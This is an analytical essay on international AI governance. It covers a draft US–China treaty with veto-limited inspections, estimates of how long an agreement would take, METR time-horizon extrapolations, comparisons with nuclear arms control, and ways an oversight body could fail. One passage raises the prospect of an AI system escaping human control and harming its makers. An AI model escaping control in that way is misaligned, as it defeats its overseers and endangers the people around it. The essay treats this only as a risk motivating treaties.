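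The draft would also let either the United States or China block inspections of suspected secret sites on its own territory, a weakness that better technology would not fix. Inspectors would need approval from a council that decides by consensus and at first has only those two members. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused country no such veto. Both governments would still have their intelligence services and permanent inspectors at declared sites, so the veto would matter most at undeclared sites, where any cheating would probably take place.

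### How long an agreement might take

A 2023 forum study examined a less sweeping proposal called CHARTS, under which the United States and China would ban training runs that were likely to produce powerful AI with harmful aims. The study put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40% if political elites and the public in both countries were already alarmed enough to consider extreme measures, and if the equivalent of at least ten full-time specialists were pushing for the agreement. It defined negotiations as serious if every party wanted a deal badly enough that they would eventually reach one, unless a catastrophe came first.

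The 40% comes from multiplying two guesses. The study gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow if they agreed. Multiplied together, these give 42%. Both guesses are one forecaster's judgement, because the study found no good data on how often countries conclude the agreements they propose.

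The result is also not the chance of an agreement. If the chance of enough alarm were, say, 50%, the chance of reaching serious talks by this route would be only about 20%, and those talks might finish too late.

For the time from alarm to signature, the study began with how long earlier agreements took:

| Past agreements | Average time in years | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 3.4 | 10% |
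| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 9.4 | 20% |
| Agreements among several countries since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% |
| Those that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. The study shortened this to four, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because frightened leaders would hurry. It also made a smaller upward adjustment because AI is harder to verify.

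Without the inspection agreements, the average falls from four years to 3.3. They probably belong in the estimate, because any serious AI agreement would also need inspectors. All five groups leave out talks that never produced an agreement, so four years is an estimate of how long it might take if talks succeed.

### Four years at the current pace

METR's measure of AI progress, the time horizon, gives a sense of how much could change in that time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

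At one doubling every 3.6 months, four years would bring about 13 doublings. This 8,192-fold increase would turn 27 hours into about 221,000 hours, or 110 years of full-time work.

| Time to reach an agreement | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Doublings at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7 | 3 |
| 4 years | 13 | 7 |
| 8 years | 27 | 14 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The slower pace in the table is the one Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured for the years since 2019, but the trend has changed once and could change again. Nobody could check a 110-year horizon, because METR sets its scale by timing people on the same or similar tasks.

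The tasks are also narrow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that horizons on other valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. Models are weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

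Even seven doublings would be a large change during one negotiation. By the time diplomats signed an agreement, the models it covered might be very different from those they had first discussed. Similarly, the United States deployed multiple warheads during the missile talks while negotiators were still discussing them.

Negotiators can move faster than four years if they have prepared. In 1921 the naval powers settled the battleship ratio in about five weeks. Hughes had arrived with a list of ships to scrap, and the negotiators didn't need to invent a way to count them. The equivalent preparation for AI is building and testing ways to monitor chips before leaders want an agreement. The CHARTS study rated this the most valuable preparation it considered.

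### Is AI harder to control than nuclear weapons?

Many proposals for AI treaties borrow from nuclear arms control, but the comparison has weaknesses. An AI model can earn money every day, unlike a missile in a silo. Private companies own most of the leading models, so a government would have to restrain its own industry as well as its rival. Models are also easy to copy. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's proposed ceiling, and a treaty could not recall the many they had already released for anyone to download.

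Defenders of the comparison can reply that AI agreements would control chips much as nuclear agreements control uranium, since advanced chips are scarce, difficult to make and possible to count. This is a good reply for now, but better algorithms are slowly becoming a substitute for chips, so the number needed for a given model keeps falling. The amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics, and the American atomic plan of 1946 relied on uranium having no substitute.

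A second objection is that the world could survive fewer failures of an AI treaty than of a nuclear one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good reputation even though four countries outside it have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider the creation of one superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so a treaty that failed four times would be useless for their purpose.

One proposal is a stricter treaty that would let members, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb a data centre where someone was building superintelligence. The other members would promise not to retaliate. This might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China is likely to tolerate an attack on its own data centres, even if it had promised to.

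Joint control of AI has some advantages over the nuclear case. A few companies train the most capable models, and the chip supply depends on even fewer. Countries that joined could keep using AI under supervision, which would give them a reason to join.

The two sides could also share a fear of losing control of AI. In 1946 each government worried about the other's bombs and did not expect to be harmed by its own. An AI system that escaped human control could harm its makers first, as an escaped microbe could have harmed the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974. A government would then have a reason for restraint even if it did not care about its rival's safety. But leaders have to believe in the danger, and Trump was still calling such warnings a hoax in September 2026.

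AI looks harder to control than nuclear weapons, and control is getting harder as China builds its own chip industry, algorithms become more efficient, and AI takes over more of the research.

### Would a pause ever end?

A body that held together might never lift its limits. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *This time is always different* that no committee has yet held back a change until it looked good and then allowed it. Such committees, he writes, have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". He thinks regions that blocked big changes have on average suffered for it. A global pause would also need alarming powers, and people would learn little during one, because most knowledge about AI comes from experience with it.

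Biologists ended their pause on gene splicing within months, and the NIH later relaxed the rules that replaced it. But the scientists who wrote the first rules wanted to get back to work, and the officials running an AI agreement might have no similar motive to relax its rules.

The MIRI draft does little to ease Hanson's worry. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including years of success in making AI systems safe and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. But the treaty has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to approve any lasting increase in the ceiling. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place, and might want to if it had fallen behind.

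It would help if an AI limit expired unless both countries renewed it. The ban on new battleships ran for ten years, and the naval powers then had to agree to extend it. Each renewal would, however, give an unhappy member a chance to leave. During a pause, researchers could still learn from studying existing models, though they would learn less about the dangers of more capable ones.

Hanson's strongest evidence also comes from regions that fell behind others. In a worldwide pause no country would fall behind, but people also couldn't see what they were missing by looking at a country that hadn't paused.

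### How such a body would probably fail

The danger that an AI oversight body would collapse is more immediate than the danger that it would become permanent, since only two of the nine past attempts at joint control under acute race pressure fully succeeded. There should be some warning before each likely kind of failure.

| How it fails | Design most at risk | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| The rules ask for nothing new | Companies' body | No audit delays or changes a model in the first year |
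| Outsiders take the customers that members give up | Companies' body | An outsider matches the members' best models, and members ask for exemptions |
| The race moves to research that nobody checks | Both | Models keep improving although declared training runs stay the same size |
| Secrecy makes inspection worthless | Both | Redactions grow longer, and members refuse or delay visits |
| A country cheats in secret | US–China agreement | Chip registers do not match sales records, or leading researchers drop out of sight |
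| A new leadership wants to leave | US–China agreement | Opponents of the limits win senior posts and demand a higher ceiling |

The companies' body will most likely survive but limit nothing important, as Responsible Care did. Its founders will write the standards, and they will find it easiest to agree on practices they already follow. A better body would sometimes require a member to give something up, so outsiders should look for a delayed release or a cancelled training run that the company would not have chosen on its own.

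If the body did start to seriously burden its members, outsiders would become the main threat to it. In Levenstein and Suslow's detailed histories, new competitors ended far more cartels than secret cheating did. A member that had delayed a model for safety would find it hard to keep waiting while an outsider sold a similar one.

A US–China agreement will most likely never be signed, because neither government has so far accepted a limit on its own models. If they did sign one that limited the size of training runs, the race would probably shift to algorithms and to research by AI, as naval competition shifted from battleships to cruisers after 1922. This work would be allowed unless the agreement also covered it, and banning the research would not make it much easier to detect.

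Cheating secretly with large numbers of chips would be riskier for the cheater, because it would involve suppliers, engineers and a lot of electricity. But suspicion can do damage even when nobody is cheating. In 1961 American officials worried about secret Soviet nuclear tests, although US intelligence agencies thought there had probably been none. Repeated arguments about access would be a bad sign even if both countries were following the rules.

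Either country could also leave. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country is supposed to give up or disable its large chip clusters. No great power is likely to do that, and Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Japan gave notice in 1934, its rivals had two years before the naval limits ended, and a battleship took years to build. An AI developer with its chips already running could start a forbidden training run the day its country gave notice.
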